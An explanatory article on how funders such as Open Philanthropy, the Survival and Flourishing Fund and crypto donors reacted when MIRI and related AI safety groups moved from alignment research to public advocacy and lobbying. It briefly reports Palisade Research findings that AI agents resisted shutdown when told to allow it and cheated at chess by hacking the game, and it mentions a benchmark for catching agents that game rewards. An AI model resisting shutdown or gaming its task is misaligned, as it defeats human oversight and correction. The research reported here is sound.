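# How donors responded when AI alignment research groups turned to advocacy

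## The research groups, their funders and the terms used

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their makers intend. For about two decades a small number of organizations did this work, mostly with money from philanthropists who worried that very capable AI could escape human control. Since 2023 several of these organizations, or people who came from them, have put much of their effort into persuading the public and governments to slow or stop development of such AI. Most rely on donations, so the change depended on whether donors who had funded research would also fund advocacy, and on who would replace them if they did not. The most complete example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

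### Research, advocacy and the ground between them

Much of MIRI's alignment research was close to mathematics. From 2013 its main subject was what it called agent foundations, the theory of how an idealized reasoning system would form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped that engineers could use this theory to predict and direct a real system much smarter than they were. In 2017 MIRI turned to a program that involved more engineering. According to its 2024 strategy update, its leaders had judged by the end of 2020 that this program had largely failed.

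Advocacy is work meant to move the public or officials toward a position, and includes media work, campaigning, briefing officials and lobbying. MIRI's best-known piece of advocacy is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, but MIRI (2025) told donors that producing and promoting it cost far more than any income it brought in. A newer example is AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that runs seven days a week. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presented it as an experiment. The service covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes a wider audience will then listen to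 its warnings about extinction.

Lobbying is the part of advocacy that asks legislators, or asks the public to ask them, to support or oppose specific legislation. Asking a senator to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, while explaining how AI might go wrong is advocacy but not lobbying. The distinction affects how charities such as MIRI can use their money, because US tax law limits how much lobbying they may do. MIRI's plans for 2026 come close to lobbying. It wanted to prepare packages that politicians could take up directly, including the legislative steps needed to require tamper-proof checks on how owners use their AI chips. Working out what such a package should contain is research, but pressing a legislator to pass it would be lobbying.

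Technical governance research, the study of how governments could design, monitor and enforce rules for AI, is the hardest of these activities to classify. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has examined whether anyone could monitor the computing power that matters for the most advanced AI, and has drafted an international agreement to halt the race toward superintelligence. The team writes papers, follows a research agenda and studies engineering questions about chips, but its purpose is political. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of the governance work. MIRI described the alignment research it still supported in-house as a small amount, so treating the whole $2.3 million as alignment research would overstate how much of its earlier work continues.

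### The groups

MIRI usually dates its technical research from 2000 to about 2022. According to the fuller history in its 2024 update, Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He decided that this was wrong and turned to alignment around 2003. In 2023, having lost confidence that alignment research would succeed in time, MIRI put policy and communications first. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI is the only group compared here that changed course, and it did so as the same charity, with reserves built up during its research years.

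The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research group in San Francisco, is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. In July of that year, CAIS added a separate lobbying organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, records revenue of $718,870 and two employees for the fund's first months. CAIS has continued to publish technical work. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists examples including a September 2026 benchmark for catching AI agents that game their rewards.

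CAIS has since extended its advocacy beyond the arm. In October 2026 it announced three initiatives to mobilize online creators and the music industry (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign page fronted by popular video creators, collects signatures on a call for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

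Palisade Research runs experiments on advanced AI systems and takes the findings to the public and to officials. In 2025 it showed that some AI agents resist being shut down even when told to allow it, and that they sometimes cheat at chess by hacking the game program. It lists coverage by The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and the BBC among the results of its work. Communication is part of its stated purpose, so it neither switched from research to advocacy nor added a separate advocacy arm.

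ControlAI is a campaign group that grew out of Conjecture, a London alignment company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, lists the investors Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison among Conjecture's backers. ControlAI followed in October 2023 and now seeks an international ban on superintelligence. Leahy is its US director, and Alfour wrote its funding plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, with Miotti and Amadori. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) The plan reports more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 lawmakers who publicly support the campaign. The group has also lobbied in the British Parliament, where it helped to submit an amendment on AI "kill-switches". Unlike Conjecture's investors, ControlAI's donors cannot hope for a financial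 return.

### The funders and the legal forms

A 501(c)(3) organization is a US charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits the charity's lobbying and bars it from election campaigns. MIRI, CAIS and Palisade are 501(c)(3)s. A 501(c)(4) organization is a US social welfare nonprofit. It may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the American side of ControlAI are 501(c)(4)s. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction.

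Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $1,843,463 to Palisade in May 2025, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy described Palisade only as a group that studies AI capabilities. But the grant was for general support, which the recipient can spend as it chooses, so it could also pay for press work and meetings in Washington. Moskovitz can also give personally, outside this process, as he did in 2026 with $10 million for MIRI.

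The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) likewise recommends grants, and its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Under its method, the S-process, several evaluators each estimate the value of giving another dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm turns their estimates into grants. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore have a large influence on the result. SFF also makes matching pledges, in which it promises an organization a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Palisade Research has raised money this way. Its *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* offered donors a one-for-one match up to $1.1 million.

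Smaller funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund pool gifts from many people and pass them on, often to individual researchers and young projects. Some wealthy donors give directly. MIRI has received substantial support from people with cryptocurrency fortunes in boom years, and in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) it wrote that the falling crypto market of late 2025 may have reduced donations to that fundraiser. A weak year for donations may therefore have little to do with what an organization does. "Small donors" is a loose term. MIRI used it for everyone who gave to the fundraiser apart from SFF, including about 50 who gave roughly $5,000 or more.

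Public records often don't show who chose a grant. Grantable's *Palisade Research* uses tax filings to list $1.7 million in grants to Palisade for 2024. The largest was $726,000 from the charity Founders Pledge. The list also includes $200,000 from National Philanthropic Trust and $150,000 from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, so the filings name these two organizations but not the people who recommended the grants.

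### Why new work can mean different donors

At the end of 2025, MIRI said it did not know how many of its past funders would support its communications and governance work. Donors may stop funding an organization that changes its work because they doubt the new work, doubt that researchers are suited to it, fear for their own reputations, or are legally unable to fund it.

The organizations themselves put their odds of success low, so doubt about the work is easy to understand. In its 2024 update, MIRI wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", though it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Miotti and colleagues give ControlAI about a 10 percent chance of achieving a ban with $50 million a year, and say the figure is mostly gut feeling. Donors used to judging research can read the papers and ask other researchers, but a campaign gives them less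 evidence to judge at the start. Replying to a reader of its 2025 appeal, MIRI conceded that it planned to try things unlike anything it had tried before, which made its record, apart from the book, a poor guide.

Others may accept the aim but question who should pursue it. Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, dissented in the 2024 update itself. She wrote that beyond the short term MIRI had a greater advantage in research, and that technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Readers of the update wondered whether staff hired for technical skill could do policy work at all. ControlAI reports that one employee with no policy background briefed 89 lawmakers in Canada in about half a year, which counts against this worry, at least for the early stages of such work. However, meetings are easier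 to get than laws, and the Canadian result is little evidence on whether a research institute should be the one seeking them.

Funding advocacy can affect a donor's reputation because the donor's name can become attached to a public demand. A grant for a theorem carries little of that risk, but a grant to a group that wants governments to halt AI development worldwide may be awkward for a funder with ties to AI companies or politicians. By MIRI's own account, journalists' reactions to its book were often polarized. Even related organizations can differ in tone. The Action Fund speaks of maintaining US leadership in AI, while CAIS gathers signatures for a slowdown, and a donor might be glad to be associated with only one of those messages. A 501(c)(4) can keep its donors' names private, which eases the concern, though Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding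 them* objects to that secrecy where such groups pass money on to election spending.

Legal restrictions can stop even a donor who is entirely persuaded of the case for advocacy. Tax rules restrict how foundations and donor-advised funds may fund lobbying, and individuals cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4). ControlAI has also chosen to limit its pool of donors by asking for gifts of $100,000 or more, and it has no means of taking smaller ones.

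It is hard to tell how much each of these matters in practice, because there are few cases and most have no earlier period to compare with. ControlAI and the Action Fund were new in 2023. Palisade did not switch, and CAIS kept up its research, so a donor who dislikes advocacy could still support CAIS for its research alone. Only MIRI has published enough about its finances before and after the change to allow a comparison. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and ran no public fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025.

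## Up to 2024: money raised for research pays for MIRI's change of course

MIRI paid for its first two years of advocacy mostly with money that donors had given before it changed course. Public appeals had raised only a small part of that money. Open Philanthropy had given much more, and in May 2021 two cryptocurrency holders gave more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI combined.

### Public appeals, 2015 to 2019

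In the summer of 2015 MIRI had a research team of three, and it spent $1.7 million that year. Its summer appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any earlier MIRI appeal. Soares (2015), then executive director, had told donors what MIRI could do at each level of funding. With $250,000 it could add one to three researchers, with $500,000 build a team of ten, and with $6 million start a second team with a different approach to alignment. Almost everything he listed was research or recruitment for research.

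Cryptocurrency donors greatly increased MIRI's fundraising in 2017. On May 30, an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum unexpectedly gave $1.01 million, MIRI's largest single donation up to then (MIRI, *Updates to the research team, and a major donation*, 2017). MIRI's appeal that December had a top target of $1.25 million and raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $763,970 of it near the end (MIRI, *Fundraising success*, 2018). This money was also for research. MIRI (2017) wanted to add about ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019.

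Cryptocurrency prices then fell, and MIRI's fundraising fell too. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports a total of $951,817 from 348 donors, with only about 6 percent from cryptocurrency holders. The number of donors had hardly changed since 2017, so the total dropped because the average gift was smaller.

The 2019 appeal, MIRI's last for six years, missed its $1 million goal. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports $601,120 from about 259 donors, none of whom gave more than $100,000. MIRI suggested several reasons for the shortfall without ranking them. Some donors were waiting for the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, to recover. A change in US tax law had altered when and how much people gave. The total also depended heavily on chance, because one to four large donors shaped the result each year and many of them gave only once.

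One suggested reason was that MIRI had begun to keep its research results private by default. Several donors said they disagreed with this or could no longer tell whether the work was good. So MIRI was already losing some support over how it worked more than three years before it turned to advocacy. Its costs were also rising. MIRI (2019) planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, and the appeal covered less than a tenth of that.

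### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made the larger budget possible, although it was never convinced by MIRI's research. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called "strong reservations". It doubted the value of MIRI's approach relative to other safety research and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. Even though the grant was for research, it also worried that a larger one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

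In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for the increase. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. Second, Open Philanthropy had since made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer stand out as much. It remained skeptical on balance, but thought there was a real chance that the research would be extremely valuable. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

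Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a further grant in February 2019 of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The grant was meant for alignment research, a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that it had set the amount by combining the judgments of committee members.

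Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750 in 2020. It awarded the money in February, and MIRI (2020) announced it on April 27 as a two-year grant. With about $1.06 million remaining from the 2019 grant, MIRI had $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60 percent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021.

MIRI's announcement credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support some of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership. MIRI added a note that other funders had supplied the money and that the size of the grant had not changed. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the foundation's share as $6,243,750, which equals the total grant minus the $1.46 million first credited to Delo.

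Open Philanthropy described its 2017, 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI as money for ongoing research and related activities, but all three were for general support, so MIRI was free to change its plans.

### The gifts of 2021

In May 2021, five months after Soares told supporters that the 2017 research program had largely failed, MIRI announced the largest donation in its history. The Ethereum investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017 had now donated 3,001 MKR, tokens that give their holders a vote in running a cryptocurrency project called MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829.

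According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 only from 2025. The announcement mentions no condition on what work the money should support. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, in the same week.

These two gifts came to almost $20 million. The appeals of 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019 had raised $4.7 million between them.

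This money was only loosely for research. MIRI described Buterin's gift as a contribution to its research program, and alignment was still the only work it was known for. But both donors gave after MIRI had said publicly that its main program had not worked and before it had chosen another. They may have been backing the people at MIRI, whatever those people decided to do next.

MIRI's tax filings show the effect on its finances. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures, given here in millions of dollars. Revenue includes investment income and gains or losses on assets sold, and net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

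| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

At the end of 2021 MIRI held enough money for more than four years of spending, up from between 1.2 and 1.4 years' worth two years earlier.

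### The change of course

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. It continued its existing research on a smaller scale and published long accounts of why it thought the situation was so bad. In 2023 it decided to turn to policy and communications, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced the change in January 2024.

Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI was losing hope in alignment research, at a time when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023, had been more capable than some MIRI staff expected. It had also gained some hope that governments would act. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had spoken publicly about the danger. Bourgon had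 also attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI would not have predicted that level of interest at the start of the year.

If governments were not yet willing to agree to a worldwide halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Research was still a priority, ranked third.

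MIRI was under no financial pressure to change course, and Bourgon did not give money as a reason. MIRI began 2023 with $23.8 million, enough for about three and a half years at that year's rate of spending, so its managers and board could adopt the new plan before asking donors to support it. If it had held only the reserves it had in early 2020, it would have needed to persuade donors within about a year, while it was still hiring people to carry out the plan.

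By 2024 even the work MIRI still called research had changed. MIRI's *Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its tax return for 2024, describes the research program as technical work in support of AI governance. The publications it lists cover ways to verify international agreements on AI and what safety tests of AI models can and cannot show. Under outreach, the return lists appearances on PBS News Hour and other programs.

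### Two years without asking

MIRI spent $13.4 million over 2023 and 2024 and received $1.8 million in contributions. Most of its other revenue came from investment income and asset sales, and it covered the remaining $10 million from its reserves. In 2024 MIRI earned slightly more from its investments ($619,340) than it received from donors ($595,907).

Contributions to MIRI fell steeply in 2022, when the gifts of 2021 were not repeated. That was the year before MIRI decided to change course, so the new strategy does not explain that drop. Contributions fell by another million dollars between 2022 and 2024. Some donors may have left because of the change, while others may have seen that MIRI had plenty of money and was not asking for more.

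MIRI planned a formal appeal for the end of 2024 but called it off. MIRI (2024) explained that it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and that it tried to keep at least two years of reserves. It had spent less than expected, and the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves had done well. Its tax return later showed that it spent $6.5 million that year, more than the $5.6 million it had projected in this update. Its net assets of $15.2 million would still last more than two years at that rate.

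About a third of those reserves came from the anonymous 2021 gift. The donor had barred MIRI from spending the last $5.6 million of it before 2025, so MIRI must still have been holding that money. Whatever the donor intended, the condition kept the money out of the research budget and made it available in the year MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In the update, MIRI said it was unsure how many funders of its alignment research would also support the new work, a doubt it repeated a year later. But it thought money might even be easier to find than before, because the danger of extinction from AI had received far more attention in the previous two years and the new argument was simpler to explain than a program of mathematical research. If money proved harder to find, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically and scale back. It asked supporters to donate or say what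 they thought, as an early sign of whether raising money would be easier or harder.

A simple message and a worried public help most when an organization relies on many small gifts, and MIRI never relied on them. Open Philanthropy, one anonymous investor and Buterin had supplied most of its money since 2017. Its prospects depended less on public opinion than on what a few wealthy people thought of advocacy, and on whether new wealthy donors would appear.

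The request for early signs was also a poor test. On the EA Forum, a reader complained that the update gave barely any details of MIRI's work that year and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that hiring and setting up new teams had taken much of the year, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper fundraiser in 2025. MIRI launched that fundraiser in December 2025.

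### Open Philanthropy after 2020

Open Philanthropy was the most important past funder, but its support seems to have stopped before MIRI changed course. Its known grants to MIRI are those of 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and a separate $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work. They total $14.76 million, about half of what MIRI spent from 2016 to 2021. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the total as of July 2022 as "over $14.7 million", which rules out another sizable grant in the two years after the 2020 award.

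MIRI later handled a small grant that was not for its own work. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) records $50,000 in November 2020 for AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about advanced AI.

The tax filings are the best evidence for the years after July 2022. The 2020 grant was worth about $3.9 million a year, while all of MIRI's donors together gave $1.6 million in 2022 and less in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy therefore cannot have renewed its support at anything near the 2020 level, though it could have made a small grant.

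The 2020 grant covered MIRI's budgets for 2020 and 2021, so it ran out at least a year before the decision to turn to advocacy. There were ordinary reasons to let it end. MIRI had just received $20 million from other donors, and has said that it did not need to raise money in those years. It was also shrinking its research program, which it had judged a failure and which Open Philanthropy had doubted from the start. Grant lists and tax filings don't show whether Open Philanthropy refused to renew the grant or MIRI never asked.

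If Open Philanthropy reacted to MIRI's advocacy, it could only have done so by deciding not to resume funding after MIRI began that work in 2023. Its caution about advocacy at the time makes such a decision plausible. But MIRI didn't fundraise in 2023 or 2024 and had enough money to cover years of spending, so the lack of a grant is not clear evidence that Open Philanthropy refused one.

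## 2023 to 2025: why Open Philanthropy held back from advocacy

Open Philanthropy funded some advocacy, but it spent far more on research and training, and Dustin Moskovitz had become wary of work that he might have to answer for in public. The best evidence on whether Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund advocacy comes from what Moskovitz and its staff wrote and said in 2024 and 2025, and from the grants that groups other than MIRI received.

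### Open Philanthropy's own explanation

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, answered critics on the EA Forum around the end of 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of projects it came across, and that most outside guesses about its reasons were wrong. He said the staff often liked the projects they rejected but thought someone else should fund them. For example, a policy group outside the United States might do better with local donors, and some groups preferred money from people without Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies.

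Staff recommended such projects to more than 20 other donors they advised, but these donors could not fully replace Good Ventures. Muehlhauser acknowledged that they declined most of the recommendations, and he ranked Good Ventures among the most open and flexible AI funders his organization worked with. One critic in the same discussion estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for AI policy, where the critic conceded that the share could be much lower.

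Muehlhauser also explained the overall pattern of grants. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks from AI were, which were most worrying, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. Most of its money had therefore gone to training people and to basic research, and less to groups pressing for particular measures. This is a doubt about the merits of advocacy, since a funder that doesn't know which law it wants has little reason to pay people to demand one. The doubt applied especially to MIRI, which by then wanted a single drastic measure, a worldwide halt.

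In another post, Muehlhauser responded to Yudkowsky's message that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Speaking for himself, he wrote that he had been nearly as pessimistic since 2010. He thought that under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power. He wanted people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue their case loudly and repeatedly, because he saw the lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. However, he thought public argument could only have a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He argued that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips, government institutes for AI safety and the safety policies of AI companies.

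These examples are a fair defense of quiet policy work, but they provide little evidence of how well a large public campaign would do, because almost nobody had funded one. Muehlhauser also conceded that writing about AI risk had years earlier influenced many of the people doing this quiet work, so some of the progress he credited to them may have depended on public argument.

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy was openly asking other donors to fill funding gaps. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it wrote that its staff sometimes found outstanding projects that Good Ventures chose not to support, such as those of conservative groups working on AI policy. It added that the source of money matters more in policy than in most charitable work because it affects how officials see a group. For example, a conservative organization benefits from recognizably conservative donors,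 and one working on European policy benefits from European donors. Many of Open Philanthropy's best grantees also wanted Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budgets.

Open Philanthropy estimated that it could typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. If that was right, Good Ventures passed over at least some of those projects for reasons other than low quality. But the estimate came from an appeal to donors, and part of the advantage came from the new donor's independence, which Good Ventures could not have supplied.

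In the same article, Open Philanthropy listed nine kinds of past success, including safety tests for AI models, public data on AI progress, hardware research at think tanks and courses for newcomers. None was a public campaign or a lobbying group. But it noted that politicians had become more receptive to advocacy and communications on AI, and that many promising new projects had followed.

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on AI governance had a similar emphasis. According to Granted AI, a service that lists grant opportunities, the call covered research projects, training and mentorship, general support for organizations and other innovative projects. That list doesn't mention lobbying, although organizations that receive general support can usually do some.

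### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few small areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop adding new causes. Rapid growth had left its leaders with too much to manage, and they wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time to follow. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that it did not reflect the value of the work it was leaving.

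The announcement didn't name the areas. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), mentioned one new subject that Good Ventures would not fund: research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Readers who knew of other cuts listed wild animals, invertebrates and gene editing. Neither Berger nor these readers listed AI advocacy. But Berger also wrote that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, as an advocacy grant easily could.

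Oliver Habryka gave the best-known critical account in the April 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong. In his view, Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and this restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. He said staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they could recommend a project only if its risk to Moskovitz's reputation was so obviously low that nobody would need to explain it.

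This is one critic's account, and Habryka had a stake in the matter. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone's work other than LessWrong, and Habryka understood the 2024 changes to rule out further grants to Lightcone. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

Even so, Berger and Moskovitz had already confirmed parts of Habryka's account. Berger's warning about limited attention matches Habryka's claim that staff could not easily argue for exceptions. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz explained that he had first tried to deal with troublesome grants one at a time, but this failed because he could not predict well enough how a grant would turn out when it was made. He also no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it, so he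 had made broad cuts, accepting that he would lose some good projects. A funder who works this way will turn down harmless projects that resemble risky ones, much as Habryka described.

When Habryka suggested that the cuts were largely about reputation or about "weird" work that had other downsides, Moskovitz at first replied that this was basically right, but later withdrew the reply because he felt that readers had misunderstood it. He wrote that public relations was too narrow a description, because his energy, attention and political influence were also limited, and he felt responsible for what his money did. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. In the replies to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader objected that Habryka's version left out these reasons. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had disputed some details but confirmed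 the broad outline.

The disagreement over Moskovitz's motive matters because different motives would have called for different solutions. If he cared only about his public image, he could have let an independent body choose the recipients. He had proposed something like this, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. If he also felt personally responsible, no intermediary could have changed that.

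Good Ventures is known to have avoided only right-of-center advocacy, and none of this shows that it had a rule against advocacy in general. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy. He added that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, but that he lacked good projects. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could run them. In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case.

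### Attacks on the funder

Moskovitz had reason to expect trouble. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows placed in congressional offices and federal agencies through a program called Horizon. Muehlhauser later cited Horizon as evidence that Good Ventures funded work with Republicans as well as Democrats, but to hostile readers the program looked like a billionaire buying influence.

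In the 2024 discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that he was anxious about retribution for his and Tuna's national political work. That work was largely separate from their AI grants, but an opponent who wanted to punish them for it could attack any group they funded. He also wrote that many people in San Francisco reviled them for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and the only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. Moskovitz and Tuna published a clarification, but it made little difference.

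The Boudin case is directly relevant to whether donors should fund advocacy. The recipient caused the trouble later by doing something outside the grant's purpose, so stricter grant conditions would not have prevented it. Any grantee can embarrass a donor, but a campaign group is more likely than a research group to take sides in a public dispute.

Moskovitz drew a similar lesson from the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the other very large donor connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Moskovitz had hoped that a second big donor would share the responsibility. Instead, he wrote, outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

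Open Philanthropy's policy work also drew criticism on its substance. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (October 2025), the interviewer complained that people worried about AI safety had pushed the Biden administration into damaging relations with China. He suggested that Moskovitz's millions were enabling all of them. Moskovitz replied that Open Philanthropy gave particular groups money for particular purposes, but he accepted that it had been involved in chip export controls and that people could reasonably disagree with those.

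Open Philanthropy was attacked over both the fellows in Washington and the export controls, which were quiet policy work. Fear of attack therefore explains its caution about politics better than it explains its preference for quiet policy work over public campaigns. A funder that mainly wanted to avoid criticism would have kept to technical research.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy funded more than technical research. Its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years to a group it described as an advocacy organization. Open Philanthropy made this grant in August 2024, two months after Good Ventures announced that it was narrowing its giving. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records the same amount for a nonprofit that promotes AI issues and does policy research and education.

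The best record of funding for technical research is MATS's *Financial Transparency*, which lists every large gift to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. For policy research, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces Open Philanthropy's entry for that think tank, which works on computing power and international rules. The table lists these with several other grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

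| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advocacy on AI | $3.0 million over two years |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | Issue promotion, policy research, education | $3.0 million over two years |
| Palisade Research | Experiments, media work, briefing officials | $1.7 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Policy research and advocacy | $0.4 million |
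| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | $11.5 million over two years |
| Training for Good | Operating costs and an EU technology policy fellowship | $0.5 million |
| MATS | Training alignment researchers | $20.0 million received in 2025 |
| Redwood Research | Technical work with outside researchers | $1.1 million |

The first four recipients in the table all did at least some advocacy, and together they received about $9.9 million. MATS alone received twice that in 2025. The true gap is probably wider, because Palisade spends some of its money on experiments and the Center for Responsible Innovation spends some on research. However, the table lists only a selection of grants, and Open Philanthropy made others that it did not publish.

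The Palisade grants are the most relevant to a research group thinking of moving into advocacy. Open Philanthropy lists the 2024 grant at $1,680,000. Both that grant and the larger one of May 2025 were for general support, so Open Philanthropy evidently had no objection to a research group that sought publicity. But Palisade sought publicity for experiments that anyone could examine, such as its tests of whether AI agents resist shutdown, and a cautious funder could defend these more easily than a forecast of extinction.

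Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* lists a $19,231 grant to a single researcher and a $423,500 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank. The larger grant was explicitly for advocacy as well as policy research. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the foundation. This was probably because of the foundation's politics more than its advocacy, since Americans for Responsible Innovation had received a much larger grant five months earlier.

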